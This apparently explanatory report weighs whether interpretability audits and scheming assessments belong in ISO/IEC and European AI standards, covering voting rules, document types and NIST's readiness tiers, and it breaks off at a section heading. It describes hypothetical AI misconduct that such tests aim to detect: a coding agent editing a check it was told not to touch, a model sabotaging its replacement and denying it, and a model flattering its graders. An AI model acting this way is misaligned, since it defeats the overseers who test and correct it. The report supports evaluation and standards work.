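# Whether unsettled AI alignment methods, such as interpretability, belong in consensus standards

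## What a consensus standard does, and why these methods are a hard case

A consensus standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, which a standards body adopts by general agreement among its participants. Companies build to standards, auditors check against them, and regulators write laws that rely on them. International committees have worked on AI standards since 2017, and their best-known standards cover vocabulary, risk management and how to run an organisation that makes or uses AI.

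The dispute is about newer methods that researchers use to find out whether an AI model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Some of these methods, known as interpretability, examine the computations inside the model. Others put the model in a staged situation and record what it does. None has a settled procedure or a validated metric. Even so, some people want them in standards now, at least as guidance, while others think standards shouldn't include methods that are still being developed.

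### Who writes standards, and what counts as agreement

ISO and IEC, two organisations in Geneva, publish most of the relevant international standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, contributes research, voluntary frameworks and expert staff. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) describes the federal government as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads.

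ISO and IEC merged their rulebooks into a single edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). This edition, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), defines consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it at minuted meetings. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it. Objectors can appeal, but they have no veto.

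The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes that come without technical comments. If 32 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft can still pass with eight technical objections, but not with nine.

Consensus of this kind means only that a committee's members agree. They can agree on a poor test or fail to agree on a good one, and much depends on who takes part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes industry-led bodies that charge membership fees, usually keep drafts from outsiders and put finished texts behind a paywall. Who takes part matters more than usual for alignment methods, since many of the people who know the methods best work for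 the companies that a standard would bind.

Time pressure can weaken the process further. The deadline for Europe's AI standards slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU paper. CEN and CENELEC explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft that did well at the enquiry stage, when national members vote and comment, could skip the final formal vote, with the comments held over for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, records a request for more openness about how these standards are developed.

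### Shall, should, may and can

Anyone who claims to conform to a standard has to know which of its sentences are compulsory. The ISO/IEC drafting rules, *Directives, Part 2* (2021), therefore tie each kind of statement to a particular verb. The clauses below are invented examples.

| Verb | What it expresses | Example | Effect on a claim of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | requirement | The provider shall test the model for covert sabotage before release. | A provider that skips the test cannot claim conformity. |
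| should | recommendation | The provider should test the model for covert sabotage before release. | A provider can do otherwise and still claim it. |
| may | permission | The provider may use an interpretability audit as additional evidence. | The choice is open. |
| can | possibility or capability | An interpretability audit can reveal a goal that the model conceals. | None, though the committee has put its name to a factual claim. |

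The drafting rules reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a statute or a law of nature. An assessor also has to be able to verify a "shall" requirement objectively. The rules therefore ban phrases like "sufficiently strong", and the same reasoning would also rule out "sufficiently aligned".

Normative text sets what an organisation has to meet to claim conformity, while informative text only explains or illustrates. An annex can be either, and its heading must show which. Recommendations, worded with "should", belong to the normative text, but an organisation that ignores them still conforms. So "guidance", a word that both sides of this debate use freely, can mean either recommendations or an informative annex. An informative annex can contain a complete test method, worded with "shall" throughout, that nobody has to run to claim conformity.

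### What conformity buys

In conformity assessment, the maker or a third party checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements. As NIST points out, someone must first define the practices to check against. An assessor can't check conformity to a standard that contains only explanation, because it sets no requirements.

A standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can give it force by referring to it. In the European Union, the European Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard in support of a law, and JTC 21 drafts it, including an annex that maps each requirement to a provision of the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes the text a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it has a presumption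 of conformity, the legal assumption that they meet the duties the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the duty itself remains but the burden of evidence shifts, because a provider can point to the shared method instead of defending its own in detail.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this route for the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. A committee can write such a standard before anyone knows how to measure the model itself, and NIST considered process-based documents especially important while metrics are missing.

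Suppose a harmonised standard prescribed one particular test of models for deception, and the test missed most deceptive models. A provider whose model passed would still be legally presumed to meet whatever duty the test covered. Leaving the subject out of standards also has drawbacks. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, each provider has to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors can hardly compare the evidence from one case to the next.

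### The methods in dispute

An alignment evaluation is any test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For example, a tester might give a coding agent a program that fails an automatic check, tell the agent not to edit the check, and count how many times in two hundred runs it edits the check instead of fixing the program.

A scheming assessment is an alignment evaluation that tests whether a model would covertly pursue aims its developers do not want. The tester might have the model work in a simulated office, leave an email for it to find saying that another model will replace it in the morning, and see whether it sabotages the switch and then denies it. The denial matters because an agent that breaks a rule openly is not scheming.

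In an interpretability audit, auditors examine a model's internals for hidden goals, knowledge or faults. Suppose they suspect that a model has learned to tell its graders what they want to hear. To test this without relying on the model's own account of its behavior, they could record the activity inside the network while it answers, look for a pattern that appears when the model can see the grader's preferences, suppress that pattern, and check whether the answers change.

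The US federal standard for child car seats, a binding government text, runs to more than 18,000 words. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that it even specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummy's clothes, between 71 and 82 °C. No one has settled comparable details for testing the coding agent above, such as which programs to use, how to word the instruction, how many runs are enough or what rate of cheating counts as failure. A model can also give different outputs to the same input, whereas a crash dummy stays the same from one test to the next. According to Bisconti and Galisai, standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. They add that for many AI systems nobody can yet offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety.

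### Two things called interpretability

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Explainability means giving people reasons for a system's behaviour that they can understand. If a bank's model rejects a customer's loan application, she wants reasons of this kind, such as that her income was too low or that she had too many recent debts. An auditor looking for a concealed goal in a model wants to know which parts of the network produce which behaviour, and that explanation may mean nothing to the customer.

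Alignment researchers usually use "interpretability" in the mechanistic sense, while standards documents usually use it for helping users understand a system. For NIST, explainability provides information about how a system makes its decisions and why it behaved as it did, while interpretability means "enabling humans to understand how to act on system output". The 2024 plan put techniques for both in the lowest of its three tiers of readiness, among topics needing significant foundational work. That ranking offers only limited support for keeping interpretability audits out of standards, because the passage is mainly about helping users and affected people make sense of outputs, rather than searching a network for hidden goals.

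*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) finds that the term "mechanistic" also has several meanings, including a broad cultural one that covers all interpretability research, and traces the ambiguity to a divide within the research community. A standards committee would have to define these senses in the first pages of its document. The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow one definition per entry, so a word with two meanings needs two entries, each marked with its domain. Their example is "die", which means one thing in extrusion and another in moulding. Without clear definitions, a provider could meet a clause reading "the system shall be interpretable" by showing users a screen of reasons, even if nobody had looked inside the model.

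### A pre-paradigmatic field?

People who want to wait before including these methods in standards often describe alignment research as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and tests of success. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Alignment researchers themselves use the term, both for their whole field and for mechanistic interpretability.

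The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thought through networks of simple units. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Its experiments come from the same sources. Neuroscientists switch off a patch of brain by cooling it to see what the animal loses, and interpretability researchers do much the same to parts of a model. Prized results in the two fields are also similar. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

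Sharkey concedes that whether mechanistic interpretability is "pre-paradigmatic" depends on where one places the field, and that the label could validly apply to it as a branch of machine learning. One can also reply that people who use the word mean only that no available paradigm is good enough for the most important parts of the problem.

Whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic matters less to a standards committee than either side supposes. By Sharkey's own account, the current wave of work entered a crisis in 2025, and one of its unsolved problems is how to define a "feature", the basic unit into which researchers try to break down a network. Even if the field has a paradigm, then, drafters would have little to put under "terms and definitions". But a pre-paradigmatic field is not necessarily unfit for standards either, because it can contain one narrow procedure that works, and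 a committee can standardize that procedure before the rest of the field is settled.

### The question, and three answers to it

It is therefore best to ask of each method separately whether it may appear in a consensus standard, in what form, and what harm could result if the committee has judged wrongly. The form can range from a requirement to a recommendation to an informative annex. ISO and IEC also publish other types of document, such as the Technical Specification, for subjects still under development. A standard can describe a method without requiring its use. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a document that specifies a test method must not imply that anyone is obliged to perform the test; that obligation has to come from a requirement, a regulation or a contract.

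One answer is to keep these methods out of standards until independent laboratories can apply them with consistent results and show that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Another is to publish guidance now, marked as provisional and open to revision, so that companies and auditors have a common basis for their work while the science develops. The third is to require developers to show, by structured argument and evidence, that a model is safe enough for its stated use, and to let them choose the method.

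## The kinds of document that can hold an unfinished method

An ISO/IEC committee can publish material that is not ready for an International Standard, or does not belong in one, as a Technical Specification (TS), a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) or a Technical Report (TR). It can also put the material in an informative annex to a standard, or reserve a place for it.

Suppose a committee has drafted a procedure for a scheming assessment that uses an office scenario with an email about a replacement model. Most members think the draft is promising, but nobody knows yet whether two laboratories would get the same result using it. The type of document the committee chooses determines how much support the draft needs, whether a company can claim conformity with it, and whether it expires.

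### The four ISO/IEC documents

The 2026 procedures of ISO/IEC set the terms below. "Participating members" are the national bodies that take an active part in the committee.

| Document | When a committee can use it | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Members agree on the technical content | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years, then renewable without limit |
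| Technical Specification | The subject is still under development, or a draft standard has failed | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Same as a standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | The market has an urgent need | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or automatic withdrawal |
| Technical Report | The committee wants to publish information, such as a survey of the state of the art, or the reasons behind a standard's requirements | No, and no recommendations or permissions either | Simple majority of participating members voting | Same as a standard |

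In the earlier example with 32 votes, nine technical objections stop a standard, but a TS can still pass with ten, and a PAS or a TR with fifteen.

A TS seems the best fit for the scheming assessment, since the assessment is "still under development". But a TS can set requirements as strict as those in a standard. If it requires two hundred runs of the scenario, an auditor can check that a company claiming conformity has done them.

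A committee can write a PAS itself, as a preliminary document before a full standard, or adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. For an adoption, the committee's chair alone can open the eight-week ballot, and a simple majority then decides. Adoption would be the easiest way to turn an AI company's published scheming assessment into an ISO/IEC document. Committees already consider the PAS for AI safety. For example, the February 2026 list of new work from ISO (2026) includes a proposed PAS 8800-1, on definitions and concepts for safety and AI in road vehicles.

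A TR could describe which scenarios laboratories have tried, how they worded the email and where their results disagreed, but it could not recommend which to use. It is therefore the safest of the four documents for a committee that doubts the method, but the least useful for a company that wants to know what to do.

Starting the work also takes a vote. For a standard or a TS, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the proposal. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five must also name experts to do the work. A TR, or a PAS that the committee writes itself, needs only a simple majority, but the same number of members must take part. Five countries with experts in scheming assessments may be hard to find, but ISO and IEC's technical management board can accept fewer if only a very small number of members have the knowledge.

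### How long the documents last

From May 2027, according to ISO, each document will have a stability date, the year until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. The committee will choose the date according to how mature the subject is, and can later move it earlier. For the first edition of a standard, a TS or a TR, the limit is five years. Before that date, the committee will have to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to twelve years, and ISO/IEC set no limit on the number of confirmations.

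A Technical Specification (TS) on a young method can stay in force indefinitely without ever becoming a standard. Only a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) has a fixed end, so people who want "provisional" guidance that disappears if the method fails are asking for a PAS. The drawback is that a PAS needs less support than a TS.

Some alignment methods may need changes much more often than every few years. For example, a test scenario can lose its value once developers have seen it. A committee that expects frequent changes can ask for a maintenance agency, which the management board appoints to keep a document up to date. The committee can also maintain the material as a database, under a separate procedure.

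The 2026 rules also limit how long a committee can spend on drafting. If a project has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, the chief executive's office cancels it automatically. ISO allows one extension of up to twelve months, but only for International Standards and their amendments, so a TS on scheming assessments would not get one.

Time that laboratories spend comparing their results does not count towards the limit, because the committee can have the project put on hold. This exception matters a great deal for unsettled methods. During the hold, several laboratories could run the same scheming assessment on the same model, and the committee would find out before publication if their results differed, without using up any of its allotted time.

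### When agreement on a full standard fails

The ISO/IEC procedures also let a committee fall back on a TS at several points if it fails to agree on a standard. If members cannot resolve the technical issues in time, they can publish a TS while they keep working towards agreement. If the draft fails at the enquiry stage, the chair can circulate a revised version as a draft TS. If the draft fails the final vote, the committee can again choose a TS. The management board can also tell a committee to submit its latest draft for publication as a TS.

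In the example with 32 votes, a draft with ten technical objections fails as a standard, but the same votes would be enough to approve it as a Technical Specification (TS). The failed draft could not become a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs only a simple majority, because ISO has removed that conversion option.

As a result, a company that reads "ISO/IEC TS" on the cover cannot tell whether the document is a TS because the science is young or because ten countries objected to a finished draft. The difference matters if the objections were about whether the test works.

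Committees can also publish competing TSs with different technical solutions, as long as none of them conflicts with an existing International Standard. The same goes for PASs. This suits a field with rival methods, because a committee wouldn't have to choose between them before publishing. One TS could describe a test for scheming that stages situations and records the model's behaviour, while another could require auditors to examine the model's internals.

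Under this rule, two developers could each claim conformity with an ISO/IEC document on scheming after running tests that have almost nothing in common, which would make their results hard to compare. Still, the rule gives a committee a reason not to rush into a full standard, because once a standard settles on one method, nobody can publish a TS that conflicts with it, even if the other method later turns out to be better.

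### Informative annexes

A committee already writing a standard, for example on risk management, can put an unfinished method in an informative annex. The annex can include a complete test, as long as running it is optional.

This makes an informative annex more flexible than a TR, even though both are informative. A TR cannot contain requirements, so it could not set out the scheming assessment as steps the tester shall follow. The annex could set out those steps, including the wording of the email, the number of runs and how to score a denial.

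National bodies vote on the whole document, so an annex has no ballot of its own. ISO/IEC rules also bar them from approving a document on condition that the committee changes something. A country that wants the risk management standard but distrusts the annex has to accept both or reject both. A weak annex can therefore be published because countries want the rest of the standard. A disputed annex can also lead countries to reject a standard they otherwise want, which gives a cautious committee a reason to leave it out.

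Updating the annex is fairly easy because the committee can amend only that part, without opening the rest of the document for comments. After two amendments, however, the next one requires a new edition of the whole standard. If the annex contained test scenarios that became outdated every year, the committee would soon have to publish a new edition.

### What a placeholder could be

Some people would be satisfied for now with a placeholder showing that a committee intends to address interpretability or scheming later. The placeholder could be an entry in the committee's work programme, a reserved annex or an announced future part of a series.

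A preliminary work item is an entry in the work programme that ISO/IEC provide partly for "emerging technologies which are not yet sufficiently mature" for the later stages. A committee can create one by an ordinary decision, recording a title, a scope and a justification and assigning the item to a group. It can then study the subject without target dates. If the item has not reached the proposal stage after 24 months, it drops out of the work programme automatically.

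ISO recently introduced the 24-month limit to stop preliminary items from lingering without progress. Committees can no longer set up a working group just for a preliminary item, so they must assign each one to an existing working group or an ad hoc group. A committee could use the two years to collect procedures for interpretability audits and find out which ones a second team can follow. It would be promising nothing to the public, and preliminary items often lead to no document.

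A reserved annex is more visible. For example, a published standard might contain the heading "Annex D: Interpretability audits" followed by a one-sentence note that the subject is under study. An auditor cannot use this, but a reader may conclude that such audits are coming and start preparing for them. To fill the annex, the committee would need an amendment or a revision, with the usual drafting and votes. It could not use the quicker procedures for corrections and clarifications, because corrections are only for accidental errors and ambiguities, and a clarification cannot change what a document requires.

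An announced future part works in much the same way. A committee might publish "Part 1: Vocabulary" and say in the introduction that Part 2 will cover alignment evaluations. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a new standard or TS in an existing series still needs its own proposal, so the announcement does not commit anyone to vote for Part 2 or supply experts for it. Of these placeholders, only the preliminary work item has a deadline by which the committee must act on it or drop it, while a reserved annex stays in print as long as the standard does.

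### The European equivalents

A European Standard (EN) from CEN or CENELEC obliges their national members to adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) includes no such duty in its definition of a European Technical Specification (TS). It defines a TS as a document that members may agree on as an EN in future but cannot yet. The subject may still be under technical development, the draft may lack the necessary support, or it may be unclear whether members have reached consensus.

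CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* gives members twelve weeks to vote on a TS. The committee must then review the TS at least every three years, and can convert it into an EN, confirm it for three more years, revise it or withdraw it. At ISO and IEC, a confirmation can last twelve years, so the European rule is better for a method that researchers may overturn within a year or two. CEN's *Technical Reports* classes a European TR as informative and also sets a twelve-week vote. CEN only recommends regular review of TRs, so an out-of-date one could stay in circulation for a long time.

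Europe's closest equivalent to a PAS is a Workshop Agreement, which records what a named group of people and organisations have agreed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC Guide 29:2024* (2024), these agreements cannot cover safety topics. That probably rules out a scheming assessment, since its purpose is to find out whether a model is safe to use. The methods in this dispute are therefore unlikely to qualify for this quicker kind of document in Europe.

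A European committee can also fall back on a TS if a draft EN fails, or on a TR if either fails. It has less freedom when working on a request from the European Commission. If members vote down a TS in that case, the committee needs approval from CEN's Technical Board before it can switch to another kind of document or stop work. Requested standards also have their own approval criteria, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

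### The annex that connects a standard to EU law

Only a European Standard (EN) can become a harmonised standard, under the EU law definition that CEN-CENELEC use. A Technical Specification (TS) or Technical Report (TR) on interpretability therefore cannot give a company a presumption of conformity. This protects the public if the method turns out to be poor, but it also gives companies looking for legal certainty less reason to use the document.

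The mapping annex is an important part of a harmonised standard. It is a table called Annex ZA in CEN and Annex ZZ in CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Training on the Annex Z to the Annex III Organizations* (2025) lists a Commission request as a precondition for citation in the Official Journal. A committee that wrote an EN on scheming assessments without such a request could not get it cited, however good the text was.

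Suppose the Commission has asked for a standard on testing AI models. Clause 8 requires the provider to plan its tests and record the results, and Annex Z links that clause to a duty in the AI Act. The standard also has an informative annex describing an interpretability audit, which Annex Z does not list. Once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider that follows clause 8 is presumed to conform with that duty, whether or not it runs the audit.

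*Checklist*, a list of points for people drafting standards at the Commission's request, notes that a standard can cover more than what it maps to the legislation. A committee can therefore publish an unfinished method inside a harmonised standard without giving it legal weight, as long as the mapping table is precise. Bisconti and Galisai want every link in the table to be traceable to a particular clause. They warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and increases the risk of litigation. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping before the standard moves to the next stage.

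The sentence that *Checklist* provides for drafters calls Annex Z both "informative" and "an integral part of this document". The annex imposes no requirements, but it shows which requirements count towards meeting the law. A company therefore has to check the annex's mapping as well as a text's label to know what that text means for it legally.

### A real case: ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025

Subcommittee SC 42 has already used a TS for a subject close to this dispute. In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, on objectives and approaches for the explainability and interpretability of machine learning models and AI systems. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254* lists 11 February 2021 as the start of the pre-draft stage and 16 June 2023 as the start of the draft stage. Publication came more than four and a half years after the pre-draft stage began and about ten months after the November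 2024 due date.

A project this slow would probably be cancelled under the new rules, which give a TS 36 months to reach the approval stage. In July 2024, 41 months after the project began, AI Standards Hub still listed the document as a committee draft, one stage short of approval. The limit may encourage committees to choose narrower subjects, which would suit alignment methods, since one test procedure takes much less work than a survey of explainability.

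TS 6254 is very broad. It covers the needs of users, developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. The part on methods runs to about 25 pages and sorts them into four families:

- Empirical analysis studies what a system does, for instance by examining its errors, testing it on specially designed datasets or removing a component to see what changes.
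- Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. A local method explains a single prediction, such as one refused loan, while a global method explains how the model generally reaches its predictions.
- Inherently interpretable components are models that people can understand from their structure or content. A structure with millions of parameters does not usually qualify.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the system, for example by splitting the work into steps or having the system produce a rationale along with its answer.

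A short extra section covers explaining data. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and the stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on when they apply. A TS can contain requirements, but SC 42 used this one mainly as a catalogue, so members could publish it without agreeing on which method is best.

The catalogue's informative Annex C covers concerns and limitations in about four pages, and an early section makes the discussion of stakeholders' objectives subject to the annex. This is sensible for methods whose reliability is in doubt. But the annex starts on page 61, after all the methods, so a reader who goes straight to a promising technique could easily miss it.

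The introduction also ties the document to regulation by offering a list of approaches that stakeholders "can use to comply with regulatory requirements". The project's earlier purpose statement, which AI Standards Hub reproduces, has no such sentence, though it predicted that explainability "will be essential" for service providers who need to demonstrate compliance. The published version says "can be essential". The committee thus became more careful about explainability in general while presenting its own document more openly as a compliance aid. A TS has no legal effect of its own, but a company under pressure from a regulator has an obvious reason to cite this one.

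### What TS 6254 does for mechanistic interpretability

The title includes "interpretability", which the earlier draft title did not. This alone is not evidence that a standards committee has accepted mechanistic interpretability, because ISO/IEC use "explainability" as an umbrella term, acknowledge that some people call the same thing "interpretability", and decline to distinguish the two.

The definitions show that the document's main concern is far from an audit for hidden goals. An explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies something that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which only has to be sufficient for the decision and need not have played any part in it. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but her income was also too low, then "Your income was too low" is a justification and so counts as an explanation. Such an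 explanation can mislead an auditor looking for a concealed goal, because a scheming model could also offer a good reason in place of its real one.

The document openly accepts this trade-off for end users. An explanation for them can put what they can understand and influence ahead of an accurate account of how the system works inside. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what she could change. The document also recognises that developers may need explanations of the inner workings. Mechanistic interpretability would fit there, even if the document was written mostly with other techniques in mind.

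It is harder to establish whether they included any of it. The document costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the free preview stops before the methods. The preview includes the full table of contents, where no heading mentions mechanistic interpretability, hidden goals or deception. The list of abbreviations includes convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition, but not large language models. The document could still cover mechanistic methods under a general heading such as global post hoc methods.

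The closest match among the headings is ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a system and observing the effect. Interpretability researchers do this to components inside a network, but developers also do it to ordinary parts of a system, such as one of its inputs. According to the table of contents, the section on ablation is less than a page long. That is enough room to define the technique, but far too little to explain to two laboratories which components to disable, how to disable them and what result would reveal a hidden goal.

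TS 6254 is therefore a good precedent for cataloguing methods that are still developing, but a poor one for standardising an interpretability audit. To go further, SC 42 can start a revision without waiting for the document's next review, or propose a separate TS containing an audit procedure, if enough members vote for the project and supply the experts.

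## The case for waiting until the science is ready

A catalogue such as TS 6254 leaves the choice of method to the reader. If a committee instead tells laboratories how to run an interpretability audit or a scheming assessment, it has to be confident that the procedure works. Some people think nobody can be confident of that yet, and they want more research first. NIST set out the reasoning in its 2024 plan for AI standards.

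### NIST's warning and its three tiers

Most AI standards are voluntary, so they achieve little unless organisations choose to use them. NIST argues that organisations will use a standard if they find it useful and practical, and that research and real-world experience make it more likely to be both. But a standard that tries to get ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

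Standards for alignment methods could be unhelpful, counterproductive or incoherent. A test for scheming that only its inventors can run doesn't help anyone else. One that deceptive models easily pass does harm if developers then stop looking for deception. An instruction to count a network's "deceptive features" has no clear meaning until researchers agree on what a feature is.

NIST sorted possible topics for AI standards by four criteria. The first is whether experts and others have identified a clear, widely recognised need for an international standard. The second is whether global involvement would make the standard better, faster to write or more widely used. The third is whether having the standard soon would make it much more effective, for instance because other standards depend on it. The fourth, and the only one about the science, is whether foundational work exists or researchers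 can improve it enough to support a technically robust standard.

| NIST's tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data; incident response |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy and other resource use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing |
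| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; how people and AI systems work together; performance of AI hardware |

NIST thinks standards would be helpful in all three tiers, so it has not ruled out one on interpretability. It says it ranked the topic low partly because researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining what AI systems do but have not established how useful the techniques are for different purposes. It also wants people to consider whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits, which would make a standard on explanations less important.

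The first reason applies equally to audits for hidden goals, although NIST mainly had users in mind. Before relying on such an audit, a regulator would want to know how often it finds a hidden goal when one exists. The second reason is less convincing for these audits. A loan applicant may have less need for an explanation if tests show that the bank's model treats similar applicants alike. But an auditor may be looking inside a model because it might behave well only during tests.

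### Which kinds of testing NIST thought ready

Testing is in the top tier, but NIST thought only parts of it were ready. One was how to show that a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, which is called construct validity. Another was testing for bias, where researchers had already done much of the groundwork.

NIST thought that other parts might need more work, and it wanted researchers to study them faster. These included red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; studies of how AI affects people in realistic settings; ways to measure how well safeguards work; and which tests are most effective for some risks, such as safety risks.

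The plan does not mention scheming assessments in its discussion of testing, but they have more in common with the second group. They concern safety, and testers may have to try many situations before they find one that brings out scheming.

A committee that accepted this assessment could still begin with construct validity. Suppose a model sabotages its replacement in the simulated office and then denies it. The committee could specify what evidence a laboratory needs before calling this scheming rather than confusion about the task, without requiring anyone to use the office scenario.

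### What NIST has done since 2024

NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, after a change of administration, with what it called "minor editorial updates". The 2024 list of urgent topics was still in use in January 2026, when Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, repeated most of it in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). She wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, but it does not necessarily represent the agency's views.

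In its January 2026 announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program runs and scores. NIST wrote that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge", and asked readers which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging. Automated benchmarks are among the simplest evaluations to repeat, so this is a cautious view of the whole field. A scheming assessment also requires a staged situation and a judgement about the model's intentions.

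NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes, rather than a fixed test for everyone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the latest draft, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

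The uplift draft comes from NIST's AI centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre will also look for "covert, malicious behavior", but this work concerns systems from adversary countries. NIST's summary of the centre's recent work includes several guides to evaluation and measurement, but none on interpretability.

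NIST's Zero Drafts project is the clearest sign of what the agency now considers ready. In it, NIST writes detailed draft standards with public input, then submits them to standards bodies. It limits the project to topics with a "science-backed body of work". It chose documentation and testing for the pilot, and the testing draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The other two topics on the shortlist were terms for the parts of AI systems and measures against the risks of synthetic content, so interpretability was not on it.

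NIST is trying to speed up standards where it thinks the science is ready, so none of this amounts to a general preference for delay. On testing, it has so far started with general frameworks. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines and is one of the plan's three named authors, says in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people with a stake in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST they need some of them "ASAP".

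An international network of government AI institutes has drawn similar boundaries. Its best-practice document on evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red-teaming, evaluations of AI agents, or how to interpret results. The network explains that agents raise extra questions of method, such as how to configure the test environment, and refers readers to other guides. It has not declared these tests unready, but a laboratory that wants to run the office scenario would have to look elsewhere for much of the advice it needs.

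### Laboratories could not apply the standard consistently

The first argument for waiting is that when a standard leaves the details of a test open, laboratories can follow it and still get very different results. Suppose a standard requires developers to test for covert sabotage without specifying how. Two laboratories test the same model by showing it an email about the model that will replace it. One words the email as a routine notice and sees sabotage in 1 of 200 runs. The other adds that the new model will undo everything the old one has worked for, and sees sabotage in 30 of 200. Both have followed the standard, so a developer that wants a better result can take its next model to the first laboratory.

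Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods. Lee Sharkey considers the definition of a "feature" an unsolved problem, and until it is solved, interpretability audits would have difficulty meeting that assumption. Two auditors who define the term differently could examine the same network and report different findings.

A committee could fix the wording of the email, the number of runs and the scoring, and the laboratories might then agree closely. Standards often create consistency in this way, so it doesn't always have to exist first. But close agreement would not show that the test detects scheming. Two laboratories can agree that a model is safe and both be wrong, and more detailed instructions can't solve that problem.

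### The standard would lend authority to an unproven method

A method that appears in a standard looks more reliable than the same method in a research paper. Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, who work on technology law at the University of Pennsylvania, warn in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that premature standards may fail to gain users or, if adopted, may give "only the illusion of safety or security". They generally prefer private standards to government regulation of AI, so hostility towards standards doesn't explain their warning.

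They also describe the opposite risk. If standards bodies wait for methods with a proven record, the public may face dangers that an early standard could have reduced. Whether false confidence does more harm than delay is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence to settle it. Lane finds very little research on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and says research on standards for emerging technologies such as AI is even scarcer or nonexistent. She suggests this is partly because people often treat developing a standard as a goal in itself.

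Lane proposes comparing what happens with a standard to what would have happened without it. If most developers would otherwise not test for scheming, even a weak standard test might catch a few bad models. But the standard would make things worse if it gave developers an excuse to drop better tests they would otherwise have run. People who want to wait tend to worry about the second case, but they would need to show that it is more likely.

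### The standard would fix one approach

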